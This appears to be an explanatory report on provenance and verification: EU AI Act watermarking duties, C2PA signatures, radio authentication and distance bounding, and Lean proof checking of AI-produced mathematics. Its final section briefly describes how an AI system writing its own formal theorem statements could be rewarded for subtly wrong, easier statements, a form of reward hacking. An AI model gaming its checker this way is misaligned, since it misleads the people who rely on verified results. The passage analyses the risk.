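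OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". For now, only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. OpenAI is adding the watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU, and developers elsewhere can switch it on. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that Anthropic applies its own text watermark worldwide to all models released after 2 August.

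### Signing what is genuine

A digital signature uses two related keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Software first computes a *hash* of the file, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can use that key to forge one.

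The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an industry standard for attaching signed records to media files. A record can state which camera took a photograph or which program edited it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file and these statements, and that neither has changed since.

A valid signature doesn't make the signed statements true. A camera that signs every photograph it takes will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen, and the signature will be valid. A detector of recaptured images, like the one in section 5 that learned to recognise moiré, could help catch this. Someone who steals the private key can also put a valid signature on anything.

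An unsigned file could be a fake or an ordinary photograph. The signed record is stored as metadata alongside the picture, and taking a screenshot or uploading the file to some platforms removes it, as Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* points out. If 5% of genuine photographs arrive with valid signatures, a website that accepts only signed ones has a false positive rate of 95%. A news agency that gives all its photographers signing cameras can enforce this rule for its own pictures, but a social network can't yet.

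### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make them detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

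In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) treats marking and detection as separate duties and states that fulfilling only one "will not suffice". The guidelines don't discuss classifiers specifically, but a company that offered a classifier to recognise its outputs and left them unmarked would fulfil at most the detection duty, however accurate the classifier was.

The guidelines let companies choose how to mark their outputs. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) sets out what signatories should do.

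| Output | Marks that the code requires |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Plain text, for example in a chat | A watermark |
| Text of under 200 tokens | None |

Signed metadata is precise but easy to lose, so it helps to add a watermark, which is harder to lose though less certain. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, notes that signatories also promise not to strip existing metadata from files that their systems transform. They may keep records of past outputs to compare with suspect files, but only as a supplement.

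The code still allows a role for classifiers. A company's detection tool has to show users whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark, "forensic detection" or something else, so the company can report a classifier's result as further evidence.

The law requires marks to be robust as far as is technically feasible, and the guidelines define robustness to include resistance to adversarial attacks. The law therefore doesn't require the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible. It also sets no minimum detection rate, and Desmarais is unsure whether textGrain will satisfy the rules. The duty to mark outputs falls on providers, but a forger who runs an open model at home can remove the code that adds the mark.

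### Keys for radios

A radio can prove its identity with a key it shares with the receiver. The receiver sends a new random number. The radio puts this number, its message and the key through a standard function and replies with the result, a *tag* of, say, 128 bits. The receiver does the same calculation and accepts the message if the tags match. A recording of an earlier reply is useless because the number is different each time, and a forger who guesses the tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

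A forger also can't learn from rejections. Karunaratne and colleagues' spoofer improved because a slightly better imitation was slightly more likely to pass. A tag with one wrong bit is rejected just like a random one, so the forger can't tell when it is close. This works only if the function is hard to compute without the key. Cryptographers haven't proved that for the functions in common use, but they have tried to break them for decades.

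The key has to stay secret, because a forger who extracts it from a device can produce perfect tags. A radio fingerprint might still expose the forger, since the signal would come from different hardware. A defender can therefore gain from using both keys and fingerprints.

A valid tag also doesn't show where the device is. Thieves can open a car with a keyless lock by relaying its signals to the key inside the owner's house and sending the replies back. *Distance bounding* prevents this by timing the reply. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, c, so if a reply arrives after time t and the device needs time t₀ to produce it, the distance is at most

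c (t − t₀) / 2.

If a car opens only for a key within 3 metres, it allows at most 20 nanoseconds for a signal to reach the key and return. The round trip to a key 30 metres away takes at least 200 nanoseconds, and no relay can shorten that.

The difficulty is t₀, because an error of one microsecond corresponds to 150 metres and calculating a tag takes far longer than a microsecond. Stefan Brands and David Chaum therefore proposed in 1993 that the receiver send single bits, that the device reply to each almost instantly with a single bit, and that it use its key afterwards to confirm the whole exchange. A thief with a relay would have to guess each bit in advance and would be right half the time, so the chance of getting through 30 rounds is about one in a billion.

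All of this requires a two-way link, and distance bounding also requires special hardware. Nobody can add such a protocol to an old satellite. A satellite that broadcasts to many receivers also couldn't use a shared key, because any receiver that could check its messages could forge them too. It would have to sign each message, which adds hundreds of bits and changes the format that existing receivers expect. A cheap sensor may be able to calculate tags, but its maker has to load a different key into every unit, protect the keys and replace any that leak. Fingerprinting avoids all of this, which explains its appeal despite its much weaker guarantee.

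### Proofs that anyone can check

The correctness of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its kernel, a relatively small core program, verifies that every step follows from earlier steps and the axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as stated follows from those axioms, unless the kernel has a bug.

An adaptive generator is useful when the verifier is a proof checker such as Lean. An AI system that searches for outputs Lean accepts will find proofs, whereas a search for outputs a classifier accepts finds the classifier's mistakes. A proof found after a million failed attempts is also as reliable as one found on the first try.

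Proof checking became important in autumn 2026, when AI systems were producing mathematics faster than people could referee it. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The proof checker Lean would reject a proof whose argument depended on such an error. *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena Project (2026), reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. For the rest, readers need human referees or the opinion of an AI, which is a learned judge.

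On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions. Readers can therefore know that the formal theorem is true without trusting either company or understanding how its model found the argument.

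Somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what people think it means. OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, published in September, shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, that this can happen with no outside force (Terence Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*). A proof checker compares each proof only with its own statement, so a reader has to notice that the statements differ.

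Small differences between a theorem's formal statement and its intended meaning are easy to miss. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied symbol by symbol from a paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. A reader has to check the theorem's statement, every definition it relies on and the list of axioms used, which Lean can print. This is usually far less work than checking the proof.

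The risk grows if an AI system also writes the formal statement, because a slightly wrong statement may be easier to prove than the correct one. Training that rewards accepted proofs would then favour such wrong statements, much as training against a reward model favours answers that the model scores too highly.

Few tasks have a checker like this. Tewari notes that there may be none for reasoning written in ordinary language, so developers have to train a verifier on examples of correct and incorrect reasoning. Theorists have begun to work out when such examples are enough, and have proved that in some settings they are not.
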